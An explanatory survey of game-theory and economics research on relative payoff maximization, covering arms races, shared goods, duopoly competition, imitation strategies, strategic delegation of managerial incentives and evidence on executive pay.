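Whether anyone gains from the extra spending depends on where it goes. An auctioneer keeps the bids and so gains what the bidders lose. Research spending in a patent race may produce something useful. Lobbyists are paid for their work, but their time is mostly wasted.

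Competing for relative payoff in an arms race can leave both countries worse off. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) includes a model in which each of two countries benefits from having more arms than the other. Suppose a country's payoff is 10 times its lead, minus half the square of its own arms. At the Nash equilibrium, each country has 10 units, no lead and a payoff of −50. A country that maximizes relative payoff counts its lead twice, as its own gain and as its rival's loss. If both countries do this, each builds 20 units, neither has a lead, and each one's payoff falls to −200.

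### Withholding help

In all these examples, players harm their rivals by doing more of something, but when an action helps rivals, players can harm them by doing less of it.

Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared garden. Each hour of work by either is worth 12 to each of them, and working x hours costs a neighbour x². Their combined payoff is highest when each works 12 hours and gets 144. At the Nash equilibrium, each works 6 hours and gets 108. If one then cuts back to 5 hours, that neighbour loses 1 and the other loses 12.

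Both neighbours get the same benefit from the garden, as with the pot of coins in Chalub and Souza's example, so a relative maximizer does no work, however valuable the garden is. Both neighbours then get zero, and anyone else who enjoyed the garden loses it too. Duersch and colleagues' general public-good model gives the same result whenever both players receive the same benefit and contributing is costly.

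They also give an example where the best action doesn't depend on what the other player does. Two players choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 4, and if both choose B, each gets 0. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 2 and the other gets 1. A player always gets more by choosing A. But when both are choosing A, a player who switches to B lowers their own payoff by 2 and the other's by 3. The only ESS is for both to choose B, which gives them the worst outcome in the game.

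### Goods that are not identical

Relative maximizers keep some margin over cost if their goods differ, as noted earlier. Suppose there are two firms, the price of each good is 120 minus its own output and half the other firm's output, and production costs nothing. The outcomes are:

| What the firms do | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own profit by choosing quantities | 48 | 48 | 2,304 |
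| Maximize own profit by choosing prices | 53.3 | 40 | 2,133 |
| Maximize relative profit by choosing either | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |

When two firms both maximize relative profit, the outcome is the same whether they choose quantities (Cournot competition) or prices (Bertrand competition). For ordinary profit maximizers, the outcomes usually differ. Tanaka (2014), in *Equivalance of Cournot and Bertrand equilibria in differentiated duopoly*, proves the equivalence for linear demand and finds that, in either kind of competition, the firms produce more than ordinary profit maximizers would. Satoh and Tanaka (2014), in *Relative profit maximization and equivalence of Cournot and Bertrand equilibria*, extend the equivalence to firms with different costs and demand, and Satoh and Tanaka (2016), in *Equivalence of Cournot and Bertrand Equilibria in Duopoly under Relative Profit Maximization*, give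 a more general analysis.

If one firm sells a little more, its rival's sales stay the same if the rival has fixed its quantity, but fall if the rival has fixed its price. This difference matters to an ordinary profit maximizer because the rival's sales affect its own profit. But when both firms maximize relative profit, one firm's lead is the other's deficit, so the rival has already chosen the output that makes the first firm's lead as small as possible. Near that output, a small change in the rival's sales has almost no effect on the lead, so it doesn't matter which variable the rival has fixed.

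Buyers gain here because the goods are substitutes, such as two brands of coffee. Suppose instead that they are complements, such as hotel rooms and ski passes, so that each unit one firm sells raises the price of the other's good by half a unit rather than lowering it. Two ordinary profit maximizers that choose quantities each sell 80 units at a price of 80 and earn 6,400. Relative maximizers sell less because their sales would help the other firm. Each sells 60 units at a price of 90 and earns 5,400, so both firms and their customers lose.

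### When relative and ordinary payoffs agree

*Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) identifies several classes of games in which competing for relative payoff still leads to a Nash equilibrium. One is constant-sum games, where payoffs always add up to the same total. Because the total is fixed, a player can increase its lead only by increasing its own payoff, so the symmetric Nash strategies and the ESS are the same.

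They are also the same if changing an action always affects the payoff of the player who changes it more than anyone else's, since no player can then hurt another more than themselves. Few economic games meet this condition, because a small move away from a Nash equilibrium usually has almost no effect on the player's own payoff.

Finally, Ania considers games where copying the most successful player always leaves the copier at least as well off. Every ESS in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria may not be ESSs. One example is price competition with identical goods, where buyers all go to the cheapest firm and firms must supply whatever buyers demand at their price. If each unit costs the same to produce, the only ESS price equals that cost, which is also the Nash equilibrium price.

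If marginal cost rises with output, there is a range of Nash equilibrium prices. In Ania's example, two firms face total demand of 10 minus the price, and producing q units costs q²/2. Any shared price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium. If both firms charge 4, each earns 7.5. A firm that cuts its price to 3.9 serves the whole market but earns only 5.2, because producing so much is expensive, and its rival earns nothing. If both firms charge 2, each earns nothing. A firm that then raises its price loses all its customers and still earns nothing, while its rival has to serve the whole market and loses 16.

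Only a price of 3.33, which is also the Walrasian price, survives both kinds of deviation, and each firm then earns about 5.6. Relative competition therefore helps buyers if the firms would otherwise have settled on a higher Nash price, and helps the firms if they would have settled on a lower one. Even in some small games with a single Nash equilibrium, relative maximizers all earn more than they would at that equilibrium.

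Minimum-effort games belong to the same class but have a much worse outcome. Suppose each unit of the lowest effort in a team raises every member's payoff by 3, and each unit of a member's own effort lowers that member's payoff by 1. If everyone chooses 10, each earns 20, and this is a Nash equilibrium, as is any other shared level of effort. If one member drops to 9, that member earns 18 and the others earn 17. Each of the others can then raise their payoff to 18 by copying that member. The same can then happen at 9 and at each lower level until effort reaches zero. The only ESS is zero effort, where everyone earns nothing.

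### Who gains and who loses

The table compares relative maximization with the Nash equilibrium in the examples above. Payoffs are per player.

| Game | Nash equilibrium | Relative maximization | Effect on the players | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot market, three firms | price 30, profit 900 | price 0, profit 0 | lose | buyers gain more than the firms lose |
| Two substitutes, firms choose quantities | price 48, profit 2,304 | price 30, profit 1,800 | lose | buyers gain |
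| Two complements, firms choose quantities | price 80, profit 6,400 | price 90, profit 5,400 | lose | buyers lose |
| Identical goods, firms choose prices, rising marginal cost | any price from 2 to 4.29 | price 3.33 | depends on the Nash price | buyers gain if the Nash price is above 3.33 |
| Shared fishery, three crews | 30 days, payoff 900 | 40 days, payoff 0 | lose | nobody gains, and local buyers would lose |
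| Contest for 900, three players, constant returns | spend 200, payoff 100 | spend 300, payoff 0 | lose | anyone who receives the spending gains |
| Arms race, two countries | 10 units, payoff −50 | 20 units, payoff −200 | lose | arms makers may gain |
| Shared garden, two neighbours | 6 hours, payoff 108 | no work, payoff 0 | lose | other users lose |
| Minimum-effort team | any shared effort | no effort, payoff 0 | lose, unless effort was already zero | anyone who relied on the team's work loses |

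## What happens when a relative maximizer meets a profit maximizer?

In most of the games so far, players end up poorer when they all try to beat each other. A single firm that tries to beat its rival can still do well if the rival only wants profit.

Take two firms with no costs and a price of 120 minus total output. If one produces x and the other y, the first firm's relative profit is (120 − x − y)(x − y). When this is multiplied out, the terms containing both x and y cancel, which leaves

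(120x − x²) − (120y − y²).

A relative maximizer controls only the first bracket, which is largest at x = 60, so it produces 60 whatever its rival does. A profit maximizer facing 60 units does best by producing 30. The price is then 30, so the relative maximizer earns 1,800 and the profit maximizer earns 900. The table lists the first firm's profit, then the second's.

| | Second firm maximizes profit | Second firm maximizes relative profit |
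|---|---|---|
| **First firm maximizes profit** | 1,600 and 1,600 | 900 and 1,800 |
| **First firm maximizes relative profit** | 1,800 and 900 | 0 and 0 |

Against a profit maximizer, the relative maximizer earns 200 more than it would by maximizing profit. Its rival knows that it will produce 60 even if the price falls to zero, and so produces less. A Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to an output before its rival chooses, would also produce 60.

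The extra profit depends on the rival's expectations. If the profit maximizer expected its rival to produce 40, it would produce 40 itself. The price would be 20, and the relative maximizer would earn 1,200, which is more than its rival's 800 but 400 less than if both had maximized profit.

These payoffs have the form of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A firm gains 200 by switching to relative maximization if its rival maximizes profit, but loses 900 if its rival is already a relative maximizer. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

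Chicken has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, so a large population can contain both types. If firms meet in random pairs and each type spreads according to its average profit, the population settles when two firms in 11 are relative maximizers and both types earn about 1,473 on average. Under one-on-one selection, as in Morgan and Steiglitz's model, relative maximizers would take over completely.

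### Several relative maximizers in one market

In the three-firm market, profits depend on how many firms maximize relative profit:

| Relative maximizers | Profit of each relative maximizer | Profit of each profit maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 900 |
| 1 | 1,152 | 576 |
| 2 | 675 | 225 |
| 3 | 0 | – |

Relative maximizers always earn more than the profit maximizers in the same market. But when there are two relative maximizers, each earns less than the 900 that every firm would earn if all of them maximized profit. If the remaining profit maximizer switched to maximizing relative payoff, it would earn as much as the other two, but its profit would fall from 225 to zero.

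Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *Interdependent Preference Formation*, find the same advantage in shared fisheries and other common resources. Their relative-minded players care about both their own payoff and how it compares with the group's average. In any equilibrium, these players earn more than those who care only about their own payoff. If types with higher payoffs spread, the whole population eventually becomes relative-minded.

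One of their examples is the duopoly above in different units. The relative-minded player maximizes the square of its payoff divided by the average payoff. In the units used here, it produces about 50 and earns 1,747, while its rival produces about 35 and earns 1,235. The player earns more than 1,600 even with this milder concern with rank.

Koçkesen and colleagues also consider parents who can choose what their children will care about. A child raised to care about relative payoff would earn more than children who care only about their own payoff. But it might still earn less than if it had been raised to care only about its own payoff too, because competition for rank wastes part of the resource and the child bears some of that loss.

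### Ahead of the rival, but poorer

A relative maximizer can earn more than its rival and still earn less than it would have if it had ignored the rival's payoff. The next table applies the same calculation to two-player games from the previous section.

| Game | Each player's payoff if both maximize their own | Relative maximizer against own-payoff maximizer | Each player's payoff if both maximize relative payoff |
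|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods, firms choose quantities | 1,600 | 1,800 against 900 | 0 |
| Substitutes, firms choose quantities | 2,304 | 2,250 against 2,025 | 1,800 |
| Substitutes, firms choose prices | 2,133 | 1,950 against 1,875 | 1,800 |
| Contest for 900, constant returns | 225 | 200 against 100 | 0 |
| Arms race | −50 | −100 against −150 | −200 |
| Shared garden | 108 | 72 against 36 | 0 |

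The relative maximizer gets a higher payoff than its rival in every row, but only in the first does it get more than it would if both players maximized their own payoffs. The rival's response explains the difference. With identical goods, the rival cuts its output from 40 to 30, which keeps the price higher. When firms choose prices, the rival responds to the relative maximizer's low price by cutting its own from 40 to 37.5. In the arms race and the garden, the rival does not respond, so nothing offsets the payoff the relative maximizer gives up to hurt it.

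When firms sell substitutes and choose quantities, the relative maximizer produces 60 and its rival cuts output only from 48 to 45, too small a cut to make the higher output pay off. A firm that committed to about 51 would earn 2,314, slightly more than the 2,304 it would earn if both maximized profit. A mild concern with relative payoff can therefore raise a firm's profit.

### When relative-minded players come out ahead

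In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (1997), Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi identify two broad classes of symmetric games in which players who care about relative payoffs earn more than the others.

In the first class, actions are complements, so a player wants to do more of something when others do more of it, as in price competition between differentiated goods. Suppose a profit maximizer chooses a, a relative-minded rival chooses b, and the profit maximizer earns more. Since a is the best response to b, it earns at least as much against b as b itself would. Because the actions are complements, the advantage of a over b is even larger against an opponent who plays a. The relative-minded player could therefore switch to a, which would raise its own payoff and eliminate the gap with its rival, so the original choices could not have been an equilibrium.

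In games where actions are substitutes, such as Cournot markets, the result needs more conditions. Each player's action must consistently help or consistently harm the others, and the game must have no asymmetric equilibrium when everyone maximizes their own payoff. Cournot duopolies meet these conditions under standard assumptions about demand and cost, even if demand is nonlinear.

Hawk–Dove shows why asymmetric equilibria matter. Suppose two Doves get 10 each, two Hawks get 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 15 while the Dove gets 5. If the player who cares only about its own payoff plays Hawk, a relative-minded opponent that also values its own payoff may play Dove to get 5 instead of 1, even though it finishes 10 behind. An opponent that cared only about the difference would play Hawk, and both would get 1.

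Koçkesen and colleagues also show that an opportunity for spite does not guarantee an advantage. In one of their examples, a player at any Nash equilibrium can hurt its opponent more than itself if the opponent does not react. But when one player is relative-minded and both respond to each other, the relative-minded player earns 2 and its opponent earns 3 in the only equilibrium. Schaffer's test for stability holds everyone else's action fixed, so it can favour behaviour that does badly once others adjust.

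In *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, Hehenkamp finds the advantage in games outside these two classes too, and applies the result to two-player contests for a prize. In *Elimination of non-individualistic preferences in large population aggregative games* (Lahkar, 2019), however, everyone interacts with everyone else in a large population, and players who care only about their own payoff do best whatever the mix of types. One player among very many has almost no effect on the total, so the others have no reason to accommodate it.

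### Imitators and optimizers in the same market

A firm can gain this advantage without trying to beat its rival. In *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, Schipper (2005) set out to prove Friedman's conjecture that selection favours profit maximizers, but found the opposite.

The model adds a second kind of firm, the optimizer, to Vega-Redondo's market of imitators. Optimizers know demand and costs and choose the most profitable response to their rivals' last outputs. Like imitators, they occasionally make mistakes.

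In the duopoly, suppose an imitator and an optimizer both produce 40, and the imitator raises its output to 50 by mistake. It earns 1,500 and the optimizer 1,200, so the imitator sees no reason to change. The optimizer then cuts its output to 35, the best response to 50. The price rises to 35, and the imitator earns 1,750 and the optimizer 1,225. The imitator has become a leader through its mistake, and neither firm now wants to change its output.

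Schipper proves that when marginal cost rises with output, imitators earn strictly more than optimizers in the long run. A single mistake is enough to move the market away from the Nash equilibrium, the only resting point at which the two groups earn the same. With constant marginal cost, imitators can push the price down to cost, where both groups make no profit.

Better forecasting would not help the optimizers much. An optimizer that knew its rival would keep producing 60 would still earn the most by producing 30. It could start imitating, but if every firm did that, the market would move to the Walrasian outcome. Selection has the same effect if it replaces optimizers with imitators, because the imitators lose their advantage once no optimizers are left to produce less in response.

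The result depends on imitators having short memories. Schipper expects that imitators who remembered earlier profits would sometimes return to lower outputs, as in Alós-Ferrer's model, and might then do worse than forgetful ones. The result also assumes that the market stays the same. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) mentions a duopoly model in which conditions change quickly. In that model, an optimizer that adjusts as fast as demand changes can earn more than an imitator if each firm's best output depends only weakly on its rival's.

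### Can a clever opponent exploit an imitator?

In one experiment, people played a Cournot duopoly against computers that used various learning rules. On average, they easily beat every computer except the one that copied the more successful player, even though an imitator's moves are predictable and an opponent who understood the rule might be expected to exploit it. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010), a later paper by the same group, explains why the imitator was the exception.

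The imitator copies the opponent's last action only if the opponent earned strictly more, and otherwise repeats its own. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's starting action, never makes a mistake, and cares only about maximizing its total lead over all periods. No other opponent can build a larger lead, so any limit on this opponent's lead applies to all opponents.

Suppose the imitator starts at 40 in the duopoly. The opponent produces 60 and earns 1,200 against 800, a lead of 400. The imitator then copies 60, after which no output lets the opponent earn more than the imitator. If the opponent instead moves first to 50 and then to 60, it leads by 300 and then by 100, for the same total of 400. To repeat the gain, the opponent would have to get the imitator to reduce its output, but the imitator never copies a less profitable output.

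This works because relative profit separates into a term for each firm's output. If the opponent produces x and the imitator produces y, the opponent's lead in that period is f(x) − f(y), where f(q) = 120q − q². The imitator switches only to outputs with a higher f, so the opponent cannot make the same gain twice. The opponent's total lead over all periods therefore cannot exceed the largest lead possible in one period. In this market that is 3,600, which the opponent gets by producing 60 while the imitator produces nothing.

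Duersch and colleagues prove that this limit holds in every symmetric two-player game with an exact potential, meaning that a single function measures what each player gains or loses by changing its own action. A symmetric two-player game has an exact potential if and only if relative payoff separates in this way. Games with this property include every symmetric game with two actions and standard models of public goods, shared resources, minimum effort and price competition between differentiated goods.

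In rock-paper-scissors, however, an opponent can beat an imitator every round. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors, and when the imitator copies scissors, the opponent plays rock. Duersch and colleagues prove that in games with finitely many actions, an opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the relative payoffs contain a similar cycle, meaning a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set. An opponent with finitely many actions must eventually repeat one, so an endless winning run has to contain such a cycle.

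The imitator's protection depends on details of its rule, such as what it does after a tie. Suppose an imitator and its opponent sell identical goods, each chooses a price, and both start with price equal to cost. If the opponent raises its price, it loses its customers, but both firms still earn zero. An imitator that copied its opponent after a tie would then raise its price too. The opponent could undercut it step by step until price was back at cost, and then repeat the cycle.

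Two opponents working together can also exploit an imitator. In Duersch and colleagues' example, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. While the imitator produces nothing, its two rivals produce 22.5 each and split the monopoly profit. When the imitator copies them, one rival produces 68 units, which pushes the price below cost, and the other produces nothing. Only the rival producing nothing avoids a loss, so the imitator copies it and the cycle begins again.

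### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simpler form of imitation in which the player copies the opponent's last action regardless of its payoff. It became famous through Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, where it did surprisingly well at sustaining cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper show in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013) that, in a symmetric two-player game, an opponent's total lead over tit-for-tat can never exceed the largest possible one-period lead if and only if the game has an exact potential. In the duopoly, an opponent that produces 60 while tit-for-tat produces 40 gains a lead of 400. Tit-for-tat then moves to 60. To bring it back to 40, the opponent has to produce 40 while tit-for-tat still produces 60, which eliminates the lead.

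In games without an exact potential, tit-for-tat can be more vulnerable than a player who copies only when the opponent did better. In one example with three actions, C beats B by 10 and A by 1, and A beats B by 1. An opponent that cycles through A, B and C against tit-for-tat loses 1 twice and wins 10 once every three rounds, for a net gain of 8. The player who copies only better results would reach C and stay there, since nothing beats C.

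### What "unbeatable" leaves out

"Unbeatable" here refers only to the gap between the two players' payoffs. If a relative maximizer produces 60 in every period, both kinds of "unbeatable" imitator soon do the same, and both players then earn zero. A profit maximizer would produce 30 and earn 900 a period, but it would also fall another 900 behind the relative maximizer each period, without limit, which is the worst result by the standard of Duersch and colleagues.

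When an imitator copies a patient profit maximizer only if that opponent earned more, the imitator's profit depends heavily on its starting output. If it starts at 30, the opponent does best by also producing 30, and each earns 1,800. If it starts at 40, each earns 1,600, because the opponent cannot get the imitator to produce less. If it starts at 60, the opponent produces 30, and the imitator earns 1,800 while the opponent earns 900.

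Tit-for-tat can recover from a bad start. If a firm playing it produces 60, a patient opponent can produce 30 and accept a profit of 900 for one period. The first firm then copies the cut, and each firm can earn 1,800 from the next period on. A firm that copies only more profitable rivals would stay at 60, because the opponent that cut output earned less than it did.

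## Would an owner choose a relative objective for a manager?

A firm that maximizes relative profit can earn 1,800 against a rival that maximizes profit, 200 more than if both maximized profit. An owner who cares only about profit might therefore hire a manager to maximize relative profit. Economists call it strategic delegation when an owner chooses a manager's objective to influence how rivals respond. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about openly giving authority to a military commander whose motives the enemy knows.

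John Vickers introduced the idea to oligopoly theory in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, developed it further. In these models, each owner announces a contract, and then the managers compete, knowing both contracts. Owners reward output as well as profit in Vickers's model, while in the other two they reward sales revenue. A manager who earns a bonus on revenue ignores part of the cost of production, and so produces more than a profit maximizer would. Sklivas finds that when firms choose quantities, the result is closer to perfect competition than the ordinary Cournot outcome.

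### Why the weight is one third

In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, Miller and Pazgal (2001) instead let each owner put a weight on the rival's profit. Suppose a duopoly has no production costs, the price is 120 minus total output, and each manager maximizes own profit minus λ times the rival's profit.

By the condition for the best output in the first section, if both firms produce q, each manager stops expanding when

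price = (1 − λ)q.

The owner doesn't care about the rival's profit, but does care how the rival's manager will react. If the rival cuts its output by s for each unit the firm adds, the price falls by only 1 − s, and the owner's profit is highest when

price = (1 − s)q.

The manager will therefore do what the owner wants if the owner sets the weight λ equal to s, the amount by which the rival retreats.

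A manager with weight λ whose rival produces r does best by producing 60 − (1 − λ)r/2, and so cuts output by (1 − λ)/2 for each unit the rival adds. If both owners choose the same weight, λ must equal (1 − λ)/2, so λ = 1/3. Each firm then produces 45, the price is 30 and each owner earns 1,350.

Each owner would earn 1,600 if neither gave the manager a relative objective. If only one manager has a weight of 1/3, that firm earns 1,728 and the other earns 1,296. An owner choosing between weights of 0 and 1/3 therefore does better with 1/3 whatever the other owner chooses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the choice between 0 and 1 was a game of Chicken.

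Equal weights are not the only equilibrium when the goods are identical. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, show that one owner may choose λ = 1 and the other λ = 0, which leads to outputs of 60 and 30. With this demand there are many equilibria in between. Any two weights from 0 to 1 are best replies to each other if

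λ₁ = (1 − λ₂)/(1 + 3λ₂).

For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 lead to outputs of 50 and 40. All of these equilibria have a total output of 90 and a price of 30, so they differ only in how the firms divide the market. Miller and Pazgal's model, in which the goods differ at least slightly, has a single equilibrium. As the goods become identical, this equilibrium approaches the one with λ = 1/3 for both firms.

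Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, shows that in symmetric games a small increase in everyone's spite cannot raise the joint payoff if the equilibrium is stable, so it cannot make both owners richer. In a duopoly, stability roughly means that if both firms produced slightly too much, each would want to cut back. Milchtaich also gives a Cournot example with curved demand and two equilibria. At the unstable equilibrium, firms that care a little about each other's profit earn less than selfish firms do.

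### Paying for sales or market share

Owners could also reward output or market share. The table shows what happens in the same duopoly if both owners use the same kind of contract and each chooses its terms to maximize their own profit.

| What the manager is paid for | Rival's retreat per extra unit | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | – | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
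| Own profit minus a share of the rival's | 0.33 | 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 4,050 |
| Own profit plus a bonus for market share | 0.41 | 46.4 | 27.2 | 1,262 | 4,307 |
| Own profit plus a bonus for each unit sold | 0.50 | 48 | 24 | 1,152 | 4,608 |

Of the three bonus schemes, the openly spiteful one, which lowers a manager's pay when the rival's profit rises, costs the owners least. A bonus for each unit sold makes a manager produce more, but the manager still cuts output by half a unit for each unit the rival adds. This gives the rival's owner a reason to make its own manager aggressive too. Under the spiteful scheme, the manager cuts output by less, so the rival's owner gains less from doing so.

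Ritz makes this argument for market-share bonuses, which also make a manager less likely to give way to a rival. An owner who can commit to one kind of contract does better with a market-share bonus than with a bonus for output or revenue, whichever of these the rival uses. If one firm rewards market share and the other rewards output, the first gets about 56 per cent of the market when demand is linear.

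### Two causes of spite

Selection on relative success leads two firms to λ = 1, while owners who want profit choose λ = 1/3. Under selection, spite improves a firm's position against the rivals it has to outlast, even if they never react. An owner who delegates gains from spite only if the rival responds by producing less.

The two causes also depend on different features of the market. Selection becomes less spiteful when firms are compared with many others outside their own market, but this makes no difference to an owner who wants profit. The weight such an owner chooses depends on how strongly rivals react to the firm's output. In the three-firm market, the same calculation gives a weight of about 0.54 on the rivals' average profit, and each firm earns 557 instead of 900. With ten firms the weight is about 0.88, because the larger group of rivals cuts its total output by more for each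 extra unit the firm produces.

### When firms choose prices

If firms sell different brands and choose prices, owners want less aggressive managers. A firm that raises its price can expect its rival to do the same, which helps both. An owner therefore does better with a manager who values part of the rival's profit, so the owner chooses a negative λ.

If the price of each good is 120 minus its own output minus half the other firm's output, as in an earlier example, Miller and Pazgal's formulas give the following results.

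| What managers choose | Weight λ | Output per firm | Price | Profit with delegation | Profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 0.2 | 50 | 45 | 2,250 | 2,304 |
| Prices | −0.33 | 50 | 45 | 2,250 | 2,133 |

Delegation makes quantity competition tougher and price competition softer until the two give the same outcome. An owner's choice of objective depends on whether the rival's manager sets quantity or price, because that determines how the rival reacts. Sales contracts also make quantity competition tougher and price competition softer in the models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas, but the two outcomes remain different.

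*On the (non) existence of a price equilibrium in delegation games* argues that Miller and Pazgal's equilibrium in prices may not exist, because of incentives to undercut similar to those that break up price cartels.

The weights also depend on how much control the contract gives the owner. Miller and Pazgal show that if owners could set both the level of a manager's response and how steeply it changes with the rival's action, almost any outcome could be an equilibrium. If owners can set only the weight on the rival's profit, there is just one equilibrium outcome, but real contracts may contain many more terms.

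### Secret contracts

A contract can make the rival produce less only if the rival knows about it. Suppose both firms are expected to produce 40, and one owner secretly gives the manager a weight of 1/3. The manager produces 46.7, but the rival still produces 40, so the price falls to 33.3 and the owner earns 1,556 instead of 1,600. When contracts are secret, the owner is better off telling the manager to maximize profit.

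Publishing the contract isn't enough if the owner can change it later. Suppose both owners announce weights of 1/3, so each firm expects the other to produce 45. One owner could then secretly tell the manager to maximize profit. That manager would produce 37.5, and the owner would earn 1,406 instead of 1,350. A rival who expects this will not believe the announcement.

Michael Katz made this objection in 1991. Kyle Bagwell added in 1995 that even a tiny chance of misreading a rival's commitment can destroy the commitment's value. Ritz reviews the replies, several of which restore some of that value. Bagwell's result depends on the kind of error, and an experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller supported it only when players were inexperienced and errors were common. Levent Koçkesen and Efe Ok found settings in which even secret contracts can influence a rival. But Ritz concludes that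 the theory still requires contracts that the parties cannot renegotiate, which seems demanding when an owner and a manager can talk in private.

### When evolution chooses the objective

Evolution, instead of an owner, can determine which objectives people pursue. In the indirect evolutionary approach, people choose actions to satisfy their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring.

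Helmut Bester and Werner Güth showed in 1998 that altruism can evolve in this way. In their game, two players choose x and y, and the first receives

x(m + ky − x),

where m is a positive constant and k, between −1 and 1, measures how much each player's action helps or harms the other. Alex Possajennikov and Friedel Bolle extended the model in 2000 to cases where k is negative, and found that spite evolves instead. The stable weight on the other player's payoff is k/(2 − k). In the duopoly m is 120 and k is −1, which gives −1/3, the same weight that the owners chose.

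The agreement arises because a preference spreads in a large population if it earns a high payoff of its own, which is also what an owner wants from a manager. Suppose everyone in the duopoly maximizes profit and a player appears with λ = 0.1. If the opponent stayed at 40, this slight spite would lower the player's profit by 4. But the opponent sees it and cuts back to 38.7, so the player earns 1,648 instead of 1,600. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalized the point in 2003 by adding other "dispositions" to a player's payoff, and found that selection fails to eliminate them in a wide variety of games.

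As with contracts, others must be able to see the preference. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019) note in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* that when preferences are hidden, selfish ones resist invasion if the population is very large, people meet at random and their beliefs about one another are correct on average. In their own model, which has small groups with limited migration between them, spite or altruism can evolve even when preferences are hidden. Competition within the group favours spite, much as in Schaffer's argument, and a higher risk of conflict with other groups favours altruism.

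### The secret handshake

In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya objected, more fundamentally, that earlier models allowed only a few kinds of preference. They showed that if any preference can arise and everyone can see it, a population that earns less than it could by cooperating is never stable.

Suppose everyone in the duopoly has λ = 1/3, produces 45 and earns 1,350. Now add a few players who are indifferent between all outcomes. Because they don't prefer any action over another, they can produce 45 against ordinary players, earning 1,350, and 30 against one another, earning 1,800. They do at least as well as everyone else, so they can spread. Arthur Robson called this kind of recognition a "secret handshake" in 1990. It would also work against a population of profit maximizers, who earn 1,600.

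DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, reply that such a strategy takes more thought or learning than doing the same thing every time, because the player has to recognize opponents and treat them differently. This added burden may outweigh the gains from the handshake.

But their argument also creates a problem for spite. A player who always produces 45 earns as much in the spiteful population as everyone else, without working out a response to each opponent. If working out responses lowers a player's payoff at all, the simpler player does better. Once such players are common, though, a player can earn more by producing less than 45. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a single game the only stable strategy is then to play the ordinary Nash action every time, which in the duopoly means producing 40, without spite.

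Spite and altruism return when people play many different games. A single weight on other people's payoffs can guide behaviour in all of them, so people don't have to learn a separate fixed action for each game. In simulations with two games, DiGiovanni and colleagues found that populations came to share such a weight if learning each extra action carried a large enough penalty. If the games were very similar, one fixed action worked in both and the weight did not evolve.

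DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary costs may look unrealistically large. Their proof that complexity defeats the secret handshake covers only a single game, and they conjecture that the result holds for several. The reply therefore shows how spiteful preferences could survive the objection, but whether they do depends on costs that nobody has measured.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when people can choose their partners, neither selfish players nor players who maximize the joint payoff are sure to prevail. Selfish players can get stuck in a wasteful equilibrium.

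### Are executives paid to beat their rivals?

Even companies with no wish to harm their rivals have a good reason to compare managers with their peers. An oil company's profit rises with the oil price, whether or not its manager has worked hard. If the board subtracts part of the other oil companies' profit from its own company's profit, it measures the manager's contribution better, and the manager bears less risk from events nobody in the firm controls.

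This makes it hard to infer an owner's motive from a contract. Suppose two firms' profits depend on shared luck and on each firm's own luck, which has twice the variance of the shared luck. The board then removes the most noise by subtracting a third of the rival's profit, which is also the weight a strategic owner would choose. In either case, the manager has the same incentive to produce too much. A board that only wants to filter out luck could avoid this by comparing the manager with firms that face similar shocks but sell in other markets.

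Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy found in 1990 that, for a given return on a company's own shares, chief executives' pay grew more slowly when their industry did well. The effect was larger when Gibbons and Murphy defined the industry more broadly. That fits owners trying to filter shared shocks out of pay better than owners trying to make rivals retreat, since the latter would focus on the closest rivals.

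Aggarwal and Samwick looked for evidence that firms set executive pay strategically, using data on the five best-paid executives at large American manufacturers in 1993 and 1994. Pay should fall when rivals do well if firms compete in quantities, and rise if they compete in prices. Under price competition, the rise should be largest in competitive industries, where owners have the most to gain from softer competition. Aggarwal and Samwick measured each industry's competitiveness by how concentrated sales were among its largest firms, and scaled the rivals' average return to the size of the executive's own firm.

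The table shows how much an executive's total annual pay changed for each extra $1,000 of shareholder return.

| Industry | Own firm's return | Rivals' return |
|---|---|---|
| Least concentrated | +0.1 cents | +32.7 cents |
| Median | +4.1 cents | +15.6 cents |
| Most concentrated | +8.0 cents | −1.4 cents |

Pay rose with rivals' returns in nearly all industries, and it rose most in the least concentrated ones. Aggarwal and Samwick's model of price competition predicts this pattern, which is the opposite of what a reward for beating rivals would produce. The published article of the same title, Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), also concludes that the need to soften competition can explain the absence of relative performance pay.

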